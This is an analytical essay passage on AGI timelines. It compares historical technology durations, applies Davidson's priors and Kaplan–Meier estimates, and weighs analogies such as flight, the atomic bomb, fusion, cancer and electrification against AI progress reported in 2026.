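| 1712: first commercial steam engine | 1860: steam supplies 80 percent of US power | 148 |
| 1881: first solar panel | 2017: solar supplies 2.6 percent of the world's electricity | 136 |
| 1927: nobody knows that DNA carries genes | 2020: biologists can read, write and edit DNA | 93 |
| 1789: Lavoisier defines a chemical element | 1871: Mendeleev's periodic table | 82 |
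| 1880: electrification begins in the US and Britain | 1960: electrification is complete | 80 |
| 1895: the electron is unknown | 1970: the Standard Model of particle physics | 75 |
| 1945: first general-purpose digital computer | 2015: 3 billion people use the internet | 70 |
| 1900: no powered flight | 1969: the moon landing and the jumbo jet | 69 |
| 1900: folk remedies for infection | 1962: most of today's antibiotic classes are on sale | 62 |
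| 1927: nobody knows that DNA carries genes | 1957: biologists know how DNA, RNA and proteins are related | 30 |
| 1930: the strong nuclear force is unknown | 1945: the atomic bomb | 15 |

Four of these spans measure how long an existing technology took to spread. The solar power span starts with a working panel and ends with a share of the electricity market. The internet span starts in 1945 with the first general-purpose computer, which ended the wait that began with Babbage. The steam and electrification spans also track adoption, which is closer to what Gross and colleagues measured for energy products. Without these four, the median falls to 69 years and the mean to 61.

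Most of the other seven were never explicit goals. Nobody in 1895 was trying to build the Standard Model, the theory that covers every basic force except gravity, because physicists did not yet know about most of the particles it describes. The bomb and the moon landing had clear endpoints, but Davidson starts counting before anyone had set either goal. His start date for the moon landing is 61 years before Kennedy's speech, and his start date for the bomb is two years before Chadwick identified the neutron. He defined his reference class as technologies that a scientific field is explicitly trying to build, and few of the 11 spans fit that definition.

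Davidson mainly used the list to argue that science can achieve a lot in a century, so it would be unreasonable to give AGI almost no chance after a hundred years of work. He recommended giving it at least a 3 percent chance. The list supports that argument well enough, but it is weak evidence of how long an ambitious goal usually takes.

### Turning years into a yearly chance

Davidson used the mean of 78 years as a rough guide. He thought it suggested a 1-in-100 to 1-in-50 chance of success in the first year, but he gave several reasons for a lower estimate. AGI may be more ambitious than anything on the list, or may require thousands of specialised systems. Scientists may also do better when they explore freely than when they pursue a goal set in advance.

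His other reason was survivorship bias. He had picked the examples because they succeeded, and had left out many research efforts that failed. To correct for this, he cut the chance by a factor of three, and his conservative estimate was 1 in 300.

To see how much this matters, suppose that the chance of success in the first year is 1/*N*. The chance of failure that year is (*N* − 1)/*N*. In Davidson's model, one failure lowers the next year's chance of success to 1/(*N* + 1), so the chance of failing again is *N*/(*N* + 1). The year after that it is (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2), and so on. When we multiply these fractions together, each top cancels the bottom of the next, and the chance of failing for *n* years in a row is (*N* − 1)/(*N* + *n* − 1). This gives:

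chance of success within *n* years = *n* ÷ (*N* + *n* − 1)

The chance of success within 100 years is 50 percent with *N* = 100 and 25 percent (100/399) with *N* = 300. Cutting the first-year chance by a factor of three moves the median wait from 99 years to 299. Davidson gives no count of failed projects to support that factor, so it is a guess.

Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, amounts to setting *N* = 2 in this formula. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explanation of Davidson's method, points out that this would have given the Dartmouth group a 50 percent chance of AGI within a year and 91 percent within ten. Davidson needed a reference class to choose a more sensible value of *N*, and Epoch AI calls the choice of reference classes one of the most important parts of the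 framework.

A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* objected that it makes no sense to talk about a clear-cut "first trial", let alone its probability, and called the resulting forecast useless. Davidson agrees that nobody could have built AGI in the first few years. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, which makes early success very unlikely. With the same chance of success over the first hundred years, these models gave yearly chances after fifty years that were within a factor of about two of the simple model's. The first-year chance is therefore best read as a way to set the median, and the main difficulty is choosing that median.

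Davidson argued against cutting the chance further because people would be unlikely to keep working for decades on something hopeless, and because most experts think AGI is feasible. The first reason is not very strong, since alchemists tried to make gold for more than a thousand years, although they had much less reason than AI researchers to think they could succeed.

Davidson also tried a check that avoids survivorship bias, by starting with technologies that scientists were still trying to build in 2020. He supposed that ten of them could transform society, and expected an average of less than 0.5 to arrive in a decade. With *N* = 50, ten such projects would produce an average of 1.7 successes in their first ten years, which looks like too many. With *N* = 300, they would produce 0.3. The check suggests that 1 in 50 is too high, but Davidson put very little weight on the exact numbers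 because he found it hard to make this objection cleanly.

### Counting the goals that are still open

The ten cases from flight to fusion include four open goals, so they allow a more direct correction. Counting from the technical opening, six goals took 7, 47, 66, 94, 108 and 141 years to reach, with a median of 80 years. The other four have been open for 43 years (an HIV vaccine), 44 (a useful quantum computer), 55 (a cure for cancer) and 80 (a fusion power plant).

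Leaving out the open goals introduces survivorship bias. Treating all four as finished in December 2026 would be even worse, because it would lower the median to about 60 years. For example, it would count an HIV vaccine as taking exactly 43 years, when we know only that it takes more than 43.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses each open goal for as long as we have been able to follow it, and then drops it from the count. It works in three steps:

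1. List the durations at which somebody reached a goal, from shortest to longest.
2. At each one, count the goals that had lasted at least that long, and work out what share of them remained unreached afterwards.
3. Multiply these shares together as you go down the list.

| Years from opening | Goal reached | Goals still being followed | Share of those left unreached | Share of all goals unreached |
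|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Atomic bomb | 10 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 47 | Polio vaccine | 7 | 6/7 | 0.77 |
| 66 | Moon landing | 5 | 4/5 | 0.62 |
| 94 | Flight | 3 | 2/3 | 0.41 |
| 108 | Computer | 2 | 1/2 | 0.21 |
| 141 | Malaria vaccine | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The polio vaccine took 47 years. The bomb took less time, and the HIV vaccine and the quantum computer leave the count at 43 and 44 years because their outcomes after that are unknown. That leaves seven goals, including the polio vaccine, and the other six were still unmet at 47 years. Multiplying the previous estimate of 0.90 by 6/7 gives 0.77, so an estimated 77 percent of goals take longer than 47 years.

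The median duration is 94 years, when the share of goals still unreached first falls below one half. That is 14 years longer than the median for the successes alone.

Several of the disputed start dates don't affect the median. If we count only published work, the computer took 103 years and fusion has been open for at least 92, but the median is still 94. The median depends more on what counts as success. If the 2022 laser shot counts for fusion and the 1998 two-qubit algorithm counts for quantum computing, it falls to 76.

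The table ends at zero because the longest case in the sample is a success, which always brings a Kaplan–Meier curve to zero. It does not follow that people reach every goal within 141 years. If we judge malaria vaccines by the WHO's stricter target, which they have not met, the curve stops at 0.21, and we cannot tell from it when, or whether, the last fifth of goals will be reached.

The longest durations also come from the oldest goals. Flight, the computer and the malaria vaccine all have technical openings between 1809 and 1880. A goal from 1950 could not have taken more than 76 years by now, however hard it was. The right-hand end of the curve therefore describes goals that people neglected for much of the nineteenth century, and it might not apply to a modern goal with thousands of paid researchers.

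### A goal that has been open for 70 years

The Dartmouth workshop took place 70 years ago. On this curve, 62 percent of goals are still unreached at 70 years and 41 percent at 94 years, so about a third of the goals still unreached at 70 years are reached in the next 24.

That estimate of a third rests on three cases. Flight succeeded at 94 years, and the computer and malaria vaccine took longer. With one success in three, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the true chance runs from about 1 percent to 91 percent. The estimate also depends heavily on how many years ahead we count. Nobody in the sample reached a goal between 70 and 93 years, so the estimated chance of success is zero over the next 23 years but a third over the next 24.

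Davidson's formula spreads the chance of success more smoothly than the curve does. For a project that has failed for *n* years, the chance of success in the next *m* years is *m* ÷ (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1). Setting *N* = 95 gives the same median as the curve, 94 years, but after 70 years of failure it gives only a 13 percent chance of success in the next 24. With his preferred *N* = 300, the chance is 6 percent. In the formula, 70 years of failure count as evidence that the goal is hard, whereas the curve reflects only what happened to three old goals.

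Mathematical conjectures offer a larger sample that also includes open cases. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal describes how the research group AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, updated the list in 2020 and applied the Kaplan–Meier method. The share still unsolved fell by half about every 117 years. Davidson's figure of a 1 in 170 chance that someone solves a given conjecture in a given year comes from this result. At that rate, a conjecture has about a 13 percent chance of being solved in the next 24 years, whether it is new or 70 years old.

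Bergal warns that people may forget old conjectures that nobody solved, which would make the waits look too short. They may also remember a conjecture because it was especially hard, which would make the waits look too long. The curve reached zero at 750 years. The group left out that last point when fitting the rate because the spreadsheet function could not handle a zero.

The rate may also have changed since 2020, because mathematicians now have AI tools that nobody had when most of those conjectures were solved. In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem that had been open since 1946, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. AI had already helped to solve other open problems.

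### Counting from the start of the programme

The Dartmouth workshop marks the start of a programme, so the programme clock is arguably a better match for AI. On that clock, people reached five of the ten goals within 17 years: the computer after 2, the bomb after 3, flight after 4, the moon landing after 8 and the polio vaccine after 17. Half the goals were still unreached at 17 years, so the median is 17 years when open goals are counted. This is almost triple the median of 6 years for the successes alone.

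Any figure between 17 and 55 years could serve as the median, because the curve stays at one half from 17 years until the malaria vaccine arrives at 55. Counting polio from 1911 instead of 1938 moves the median to 44 years.

After the malaria vaccine, the curve stays at one third of goals unreached. Apart from the War on Cancer, which reached its 55th anniversary in December 2026, only fusion has had a programme for more than 55 years without success. The curve therefore gives almost no information about a 70-year-old programme. It would stay flat whether the remaining goals were five years away or impossible.

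Five of the ten programmes finished within 17 years. Of the five that lasted longer, only the one for malaria has succeeded so far. This suggests that the ten cases fall into two groups, and that a single median describes neither well.

### What the method cannot repair

A Kaplan–Meier estimate is only as good as its sample, and this sample is hand-picked. Other researchers have picked different cases. *Overview*, a guide to a dataset on how research fields develop, lists ten technologies chosen for their importance and ambition, including fusion and quantum computing but also cultured meat, machines that build with atomic precision and treatments to reverse ageing. Its compilers also collected data on reusable rockets but left them out because companies and governments had developed them mostly outside universities. That was reasonable for a study of academic fields, but it removed a goal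 that engineers have reached. The dataset mainly records when a field became self-sustaining rather than when it achieved its aim, so its dates cannot simply be added to the ten cases in this sample.

Abandoned goals are a bigger problem. The method assumes that a goal which drops out of the count would have done as well afterwards as the goals that stayed in. That is plausible when a case drops out only because we have reached December 2026, but not when people give up, since they tend to give up on projects that are going badly. If we found ten forgotten technologies that their backers had abandoned after five years, and recorded them as dropping out then, the curve would not change, because all ten would have left before the first success at seven years.

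It would be better to record such goals as unreached as of today, if nobody has achieved them since. This can raise the median considerably. Adding one goal open for more than 141 years to the ten cases leaves the median at 94 years, but adding two raises it to 108 and adding four to 141. With six, there is no median, because more than half of the goals remain unreached at the end of the curve. Robert Boyle's list alone includes a couple of candidates, such as turning other metals into gold at a worthwhile price.

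*Some examples of technology timelines* shows the same effect in its tally of countries that tried to get the nuclear bomb, including those that failed. Only about a quarter of the countries succeeded, so there is no median time to success for the whole group.

Some goals may also be impossible. *Some examples of technology timelines* considers whether AGI might turn out like perpetual motion, which physics rules out, or like flying cars, which have existed as prototypes since at least 1926 but never caught on. Methods based on durations cannot distinguish an impossible goal from a very slow one, because both stay open.

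Davidson dealt with this by setting aside some probability that AGI is impossible, usually 10 or 20 percent at the start, and raising it with each year of failure. How fast it rises depends on how soon someone expected success. With a start of 20 percent and *N* = 300, it rises to only 23 percent by 2020, because someone who expected to wait centuries would not be surprised by 64 years of failure. With *N* = 50, it rises to 37 percent. Allowing for impossibility lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2 to 3.2 percent when *N* = 300, and from 12 to 7.9 percent when *N* = 50. The starting figures are judgements that cannot be checked against historical durations.

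Finally, the method cannot correct for programmes that, like the Manhattan Project and Apollo, began because success already looked close. Their short durations are accurate but measure the last stage of a longer effort. A forecaster can use them only after deciding whether the new programme has reached the same stage, which requires more evidence than the dates.

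## What separates the quick goals from the slow ones

Forecasters need more than dates to judge whether a new goal is more like the atomic bomb or more like fusion. Some look for a working example in nature. Others ask whether the missing knowledge is scientific or practical, or whether all the necessary parts already exist.

### Birds, stars and clerks

A natural existence proof is something in nature that already does what people want a technology to do. Birds fly, stars run on fusion, and people who recover from polio become immune to it. The table sorts the ten cases by whether people had such an example.

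| Goal | Natural example | Years from technical opening |
|---|---|---|
| Polio vaccine | Immunity after infection | 47 |
| Fusion power plant | Stars | 80+ |
| Flight | Birds | 94 |
| Computer | Clerks calculating by fixed rules | 108 |
| Malaria vaccine | Partial immunity | 141 |
| Atomic bomb | None | 7 |
| HIV vaccine | Almost none | 43+ |
| Useful quantum computer | None | 44+ |
| Cure for cancer | A few tumours that shrink untreated | 55+ |
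| Moon landing | None | 66 |

The goals with a good natural example were slower, if anything. People have reached four of those five, compared with two of the five without an example, but that comparison isn't fair either, because people have had longer to work on the goals with an example. Their technical openings came about eighty years earlier on average.

An example from nature may also be weaker evidence than it seems. The astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that an aeroplane could not carry a man. Birds were not a counterexample, because his argument was about size and the heaviest flying birds weigh only about 20 kilograms.

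The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks natural examples can sometimes help with timing too. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Kokotajlo imagines an optimist in the late 1800s who thinks flight depends on an engine's power for its weight, and predicts that people will fly within a few years of engines matching bird muscle by that measure. A sceptic replies that nobody knows how birds soar or steer, and that evolution needed billions of generations to produce them.

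Kokotajlo guessed that the optimist would have been right, and then had an assistant collect figures for old engines. The trend in those figures reached the level of bird muscle at about the time the Wrights flew. He concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but not the decade in which it was invented.

His explanation is that spare power makes the design problem easier. With engines 100 times more powerful for their weight, somebody could have flown a crude machine with a rotor at each end, without the Wrights' discoveries. He also argues that the complexity of an animal is almost no evidence that a machine will be hard to build, because evolution produces complicated, efficient animals even where a simple, wasteful design would do. Aeroplanes use energy far less efficiently than birds and cannot flap their wings, but they are still useful. (His real target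 is the argument that AI must be far off because the brain is complex.)

Kokotajlo notes a flaw in the engine figures. For many steam engines, his assistant could find only the weight of the whole locomotive, which makes the early engines look worse than they were. He thinks the correction would be slight. A high power-to-weight ratio was also not enough on its own for flight. Samuel Langley's engine weighed about 4 pounds per horsepower and the Wrights' weighed 15, but Langley's machine fell into the river. This still fits the claim about decades, since both machines were tried in the same month.

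Fusion is a harder test for this method. A physicist in 1951 might have measured progress by temperature and predicted a power plant soon after machines became hotter than the centre of the sun. Tokamaks passed that temperature in the 1970s, but the sun also relies on the gravity of its enormous mass to hold its fuel together, which no laboratory can copy. Even a perfect copy would make a poor power plant, because a cubic metre of the sun's core produces less than 300 watts, roughly the body heat of three people. So a reactor has to burn its fuel far faster than the sun does.

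Kokotajlo imagines a sceptic who objects that we don't know what the key variables are, and the fusion case supports that objection. Power-to-weight ratio looks like the obvious key variable for flight only in hindsight. Kokotajlo calls flight weak evidence and says he would like to see a study of more cases.

A natural example is useful to forecasters because they can check for one before anyone reaches the goal. But it mainly lowers the probability that the goal is impossible, and is little help in predicting whether the wait will be ten years or a hundred.

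### Why the moon was easier than the ghetto

In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), the economist Richard Nelson asked why a country that had put men on the moon could not provide safety, health and good schools for many of its people. According to the summary in Issues in Science and Technology's *Can a Moonshot Fix Poverty After All?*, his answer was that the people involved in Apollo, unlike those dealing with urban poverty, largely agreed on what they wanted, had a decent idea of how to do it, and could easily see what worked.

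Nelson (2002) accepts in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How* that money is part of the explanation. Drug companies neglect some tropical diseases because the patients are poor. But many problems remain unsolved even though solving them would make somebody rich. Nelson thinks the main difference is the strength of the science behind a technology. Strong science helps inventors see which paths are likely to be dead ends, and it lets them test ideas cheaply, in wind tunnels and pilot plants for example, instead of building everything at full size.

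He then suggests that some fields have stronger science than others in large part because experiments are easier in them. Researchers need to isolate the thing they are testing, repeat the test, and trust that a result in the laboratory will hold outside it. Sailors learned that limes prevent scurvy long before anyone knew about vitamins, because almost anyone can follow the instruction "swallow lime juice". A teaching method that works in one school may fail in the next, and nobody can say exactly what the first teacher did. In *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited*, Nelson (2011) still cited education as an area of little progress.

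This improves on the distinction between science-limited and engineering-limited goals because it explains how a goal can move from one group to the other. Polio moved in 1949, when John Enders's team grew the virus in ordinary human cells, which made experiments much easier. Fusion took longer to move because a new experiment could require a new machine.

The atomic bomb fits this pattern less well. The Manhattan Project took three years, even though nobody could test the idea with a small nuclear explosion. Physicists could instead measure how neutrons behave in small samples and calculate what a large mass would do. They could also test much of the rest of the bomb without a nuclear explosion. Reliable theory can evidently replace some experiments, but fusion researchers in the 1950s also thought their theory was reliable.

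Nelson calls his explanation preliminary, and one of his examples looks weaker now. In 2002 he contrasted testicular cancer, which doctors could cure, with breast cancer, where he saw continuing disputes about which treatments worked. But deaths from breast cancer were already falling by then, largely because of better treatment.

### Three rules for technological fixes

In 2008 Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy at Arizona State University, proposed three rules for deciding when research is likely to solve a social problem quickly. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* sets them out:

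1. The technology must contain most of the link between cause and effect. A vaccine works even in a badly run health system, whereas knowledge about teaching reading has to pass through training, incentives and organisations.
2. People must be able to judge the results by fairly uncontroversial standards.
3. The research should improve a standard technical core that already exists.

Sarewitz and Nelson say nobody should promise quick results on a problem that doesn't meet these rules. They say funders should instead describe the work as exploration, with "a significant chance of failure".

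The rules were meant for social problems, but they are specific enough to try on these cases. The table applies them to each programme, using what people knew when it started.

| Goal | Does the technology do most of the job? | Can people agree on success? | Did a working core exist? | Years from programme start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb (1942) | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
| Moon landing (1961) | Yes | Yes | Yes, rockets had reached orbit | 8 |
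| Polio vaccine (1938) | Yes | Yes, with a large trial | Vaccines for other diseases | 17 |
| HIV vaccine (1984) | Yes | Yes, with a large trial | Vaccines for other diseases | 42+ |
| Cure for cancer (1971) | Not for most cancers | No, critics argued over death and survival rates | For a few cancers | 55+ |

The rules work well for the moon landing and the search for a cancer cure, and a careful reader could have applied them at the time. In 1971 nobody knew what made a cell cancerous, so no drug could target the cause of cancer as a whole. Someone using the rules would have told Congress not to expect a cure as quickly as Apollo had reached the moon.

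The rules work badly for the bomb, which had no technical core when the Manhattan Project began. Yet the physicist Alvin Weinberg, an early champion of technological fixes, treated the project as the model for them because the bomb avoided the need for diplomacy. Even the first rule is debatable if the goal is to end a war rather than to destroy a city.

The polio and HIV vaccines are a bigger problem for the rules, which give them the same score. Sarewitz and Nelson use vaccines as their main example of success, and the core they have in mind is the vaccine itself, which goes back more than two centuries. One could argue that HIV has no real core because the methods that worked for other viruses do not work for it, but this was much less clear in 1984, as the US government's optimism that year shows. The rules are better at separating vaccines from reading lessons than easy vaccines from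 hard ones.

The core does not always include strong science either. The slides *The uneven evolution of human know how* list vaccines as an effective approach with a "shallow scientific base". An old method could work without deeper science when it happened to suit a new disease. For HIV, researchers have had to learn far more about the immune system than earlier vaccine makers knew.

The economists Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz treat the rules as a way to screen technologies within a longer process of choosing between them. That seems sensible, because forecasters can use the rules to spot goals that are unlikely to be quick. A goal that passes may still be slow.

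### Uncertain experts and confused ones

Richard Korzekwa, a researcher at AI Impacts, offers another way to tell whether enough science is in place. He looked at major advances such as the laser, penicillin, the transistor and nuclear weapons, and found that experts often disagreed about which methods would work until somebody succeeded, but tended to agree on the outline of the problem. For instance, researchers argued about whether penicillin was stable enough to use as a drug, but did not dispute that the mould made something that stopped bacteria. Korzekwa describes such communities as uncertain rather than confused, and says that confused ones have not made major advances.

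A reader pointed out that experts were still arguing about how birds soar when the aeroplane was invented. Korzekwa accepted that flight might be a counterexample. His impression was that everyone had been pretty confused in 1903, though he said he did not know much about the subject.

He probably conceded too much. The Wrights started with some wrong figures, but they knew which problems they had to solve, and they did not have to settle how birds soar. Newcomb was confused about flight, but he wasn't trying to build an aeroplane.

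Cancer research in 1971 looks like a better example of confusion. Fusion shows why the distinction between uncertainty and confusion is hard to use. In the 1950s, fusion researchers seemed merely uncertain, because they knew what a reactor had to achieve and had several designs to try. They learned only later how much they had not known about turbulence.

Korzekwa says he has not rigorously checked his patterns. His examples are also successes, mostly ones with a clear date, so they can't show how often confused communities fail. To test the claim, someone would need to find forgotten projects and judge how confused their members were, preferably without knowing how the projects ended.

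### Ripeness

Jason Crawford starts counting later than any of the start dates used for the ten cases. In his model for Roots of Progress, an invention's delay counts only from when it was technically possible and had a market. Technical possibility includes the underlying science, components, materials and ways to manufacture them. Crawford is not surprised if a recent invention then takes many more years, or if one from the eighteenth or nineteenth century took several more decades, because people still have to think of the idea, find money and try things that fail.

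In 2026, Brian Potter tested a similar idea by using Claude, an AI model, to assess whether a wide range of inventions could have been made earlier. According to the summary in Marginal Revolution, most could not have been, and this suggests that useful technologies usually arrive quite quickly once they become possible. The aeroplane, which arrived fifteen years after light engines appeared, fits this pattern.

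Among the exceptions, the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete came very late, and the Jacquard loom and canning came fairly late. The first stethoscope was a roll of paper, so a shortage of parts cannot explain the wait. Canning needed jars, corks and boiling water, and Nicolas Appert made it work without knowing that microbes spoil food.

Potter's study depends on a model's judgement of what people could have done. He published the full prompt and output, so anyone can check an individual date, but only by making the same kind of judgement. The model also learned from histories written by people who knew which design had succeeded. The first successful aeroplane had a light petrol engine, which makes such an engine look essential. If the Wrights were right that the engines of the 1850s were good enough, the aeroplane belongs with the late inventions.

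Crawford's model has a related weakness. A reader objected that it isn't really falsifiable, because some social or cultural obstacle can always explain a delay. Crawford was once surprised that navies did not signal with flags until the late 1700s, but then learned that sailors needed telescopes to read distant flags. Counting from the invention of the telescope makes the delay much less puzzling. That explanation may well be correct, but a determined historian can probably find a missing prerequisite for almost any late invention.

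With those warnings, here is a rough attempt to date the last missing piece for the six goals that people have reached:

| Goal | Last missing piece | Years from then to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Polio vaccine | 1949: virus grown in ordinary human cells | 6 |
| Atomic bomb | 1938: fission found | 7 |
| Moon landing | 1957: a rocket reaches orbit | 12 |
| Flight | Late 1880s: light engines | About 15 |
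| Malaria vaccine | 1984: gene for the parasite's surface protein isolated | 37 |
| Computer | 1886: Peirce suggests logic with electrical switches | 59 |

The median wait is between 13 and 14 years when counted from the last missing piece, compared with 80 years for the same goals when counted from the technical opening. Ripeness therefore explains far more of the difference between quick and slow goals than a natural example does. This result is partly circular, because the last missing piece is easy to recognise once the goal has been reached, and choosing a piece close to the finish makes the wait look short. For example, counting from the Wrights' control system would reduce the wait for flight from 15 years to about one.

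### What people could have seen at the time

Ripeness is the best of these predictors in hindsight but probably the hardest to use in advance. George Cayley in 1809, the makers of the 1935 polio vaccines and Homi Bhabha in 1955 all had some reason to think the important pieces were in place.

Working through the numbers helps, but not reliably. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls reached the right conclusion about the bomb this way despite a huge error, but Cayley also worked through the numbers and was still wrong about engines.

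A forecaster can more easily observe how long it takes to learn whether an idea works. The Wrights needed one autumn for their wing tests, while fusion and HIV researchers sometimes waited about six years for a single machine or trial. These waits can be measured while a goal is still unmet, and they limit how quickly researchers can recover from a mistake, but they don't show how many mistakes remain. Quantum computing teams can run a test thousands of times on one machine, but they still have to design and build the next, larger machine.

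Forecasters can also compare a programme's early worries with its later setbacks. By mid-1966 NASA had largely dealt with its main worries of 1961, and even the fatal fire of 1967 did not reveal a gap in the basic science. Fusion researchers, however, were still discovering new problems with their plasmas in the early 1980s. By then forecasters had good reason to distrust a fusion schedule that allowed only for known problems.

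## Which cases resemble AGI

Forecasters have compared AGI to most of these cases. Which comparisons fit depends partly on how far AI has come, and by late 2026 some prominent people thought AGI already existed.

### Is AGI still an open goal?

When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed people to "the AGI era". Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. Neither man gave a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Several Australian specialists disagreed with OpenAI in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here* (2026). Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, says the term's meaning has drifted since the time when only technical papers used it.

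Recent results explain the enthusiasm. The ARC-AGI-3 test puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal. When the test came out in March, no leading model had scored 1 percent. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the organisers' standard software and 99.9 percent with software that preserves its reasoning between moves.

On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He produced the proof with the company's model Claude, and it ran to more than 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. It passed an independent expert's technical checks, but the institute that offers a $1 million prize for one had not yet recognised it, according to Inc. Russia. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since cut the proof to 76,000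 lines.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra and similar models can now finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length has been doubling every 3.6 months. METR had to add much longer tasks to keep up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

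Models do worse when the work needs judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate* (2026), the AI researcher Yann LeCun points out that no car can yet drive itself everywhere, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours.

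AGI has to match people at virtually any cognitive task, so these failures show that it has not yet been achieved. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) similarly calls Astra "proto-AGI". But the gap is now small enough that people can disagree about whether AGI has arrived, which was not true of any AI system when Davidson made his estimates.

### Flight and the bomb

In the best-known comparison with flight, Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2021 that the size of a neural network and the length of its training might matter for AI as engine power had mattered for aeroplanes. If so, researchers would be able to build human-level AI within a few years of training a network as large as the brain for the equivalent of a human lifetime. If that proved too hard, they could make the network ten times larger and try again. By his figures, the biggest network at the time was about a thousandth of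 the brain's size.

The main objection is that size and training may not be enough for AGI. People learn from far less data than AI models do. Kokotajlo replied that a critic must show both that AGI needs the missing ability and that researchers will not find it soon. He suggested a critic could argue that an AI that learned slowly from experience could not run a company or lead an army, because the world would change before it had learned enough. He called this a good argument but did not accept it.

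Events since then partly support the critic. Models have improved fastest at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check millions of practice answers. They lag in areas where success is hard to define or slow to confirm.

The comparison with flight also draws on the pessimism of experts. In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that experts who do not see how to build something feel much the same whether it is fifty years away or two. He concedes that people also said flight was decades away when it really was. Expert pessimism is therefore weak evidence that AGI is far off, but it is not evidence that AGI is near. The comparison also fits AI less well than it used to, because many of the people closest to the work are now optimists. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, recently raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50 to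 65 percent. Optimistic experts can also be wrong, as Homi Bhabha was when he forecast controlled fusion.

People who expect a sudden change often compare AGI to the atomic bomb. AI progress might grow like a chain reaction if each improvement helped researchers make more than one further improvement of the same size. One reader replied to the LessWrong post *AGI is at least as far away as nuclear fusion* by arguing that AGI would sustain itself once achieved and was therefore "more like a nuclear bomb than like a nuclear reactor".

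Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had a formula for the critical mass of an atomic bomb, though they put the wrong numbers into it, and nobody has an equivalent formula for AI. A bomb has no useful smaller version, whereas companies have sold steadily better AI models for years. Physicists knew the main facts about fission before the Manhattan Project was funded, but AI companies are spending heavily before researchers agree on what AGI still requires.

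Even supporters of the comparison do not use it to set a date. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on their book's website, that Leo Szilard foresaw the chain reaction but could not have predicted when a bomb would be ready.

### Fusion and cancer

*Perpetually 5 to 10 Years Away* (Chambers, 2026) predicts that the expected date for AGI will keep moving back, as fusion's has. The LessWrong post makes a more detailed case, arguing that scientists understand the physical laws behind fusion and still have no power plant, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence. The post gave fusion less than a 50% chance of "positive energy" by 2035. If that means scientific gain, the National Ignition Facility achieved it in December 2022.

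Fusion is also a reason to be careful about extrapolating trends. Tokamaks improved exponentially for about 25 years, but no power plant followed. The doublings METR measured could likewise be real progress that still leaves other obstacles to AGI.

One reader objected that AI experts, unlike fusion experts, have tended to be too pessimistic. The author replied that people have been too optimistic about thinking machines since Charles Babbage. Both can cite examples, so past forecasts do not show who is right. A better objection is that an AI model that falls short of AGI can still earn money to pay for the next one, while an experimental fusion reactor sells no electricity. Companies also release new AI models every few months, whereas fusion researchers often wait years for a new machine.

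In 2023, the programmer Steve Newman compared AGI to cancer in Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*. He argued that people discover the full size of some problems only as they solve parts of them. Engineers could not learn how a driverless car copes with a fire scene until the car could stay in its lane. Once doctors had drugs that attacked cancer cells, they learned that different patients needed different drugs. Similarly, people assumed that a computer would need general intelligence to play chess until they built one that played well without it.

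Cancers need separate treatments, while a single AI model can improve at law, programming and translation together. Newman anticipated this objection and replied that such tasks were all of one kind, which a qualified person could finish in minutes without revising anything. He compared the models to a tennis player who wins four tournaments and still can't race a bicycle. His reply is less convincing now that models finish week-long tasks, but their poor results on judgement support his broader point that success at one kind of work may not carry over to another.

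Some people think whole areas of science are still missing. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. It claims that large language models have made no progress on any of them. That seems too strong, since models could hardly finish a week's work if they had not become more reliable. But if even one of the six needs a new discovery, AGI is still science-limited, and nobody can say how long that discovery will take.

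### Electricity

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to the electrification of factories. Early factory owners often replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners rearranged their buildings around many small motors. In the slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says AI will transform the economy "over decades." He and Kapoor expect new AI methods, the products built on them, and the adoption of those products to move at different speeds.

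Critics think electricity is too small a comparison. When machines took over from muscles, people moved to mental work, and *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* asks what they would move to if machines took over that too. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably reply that they do not expect the kind of AI the critics assume. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another critical essay, notes that the two consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent.

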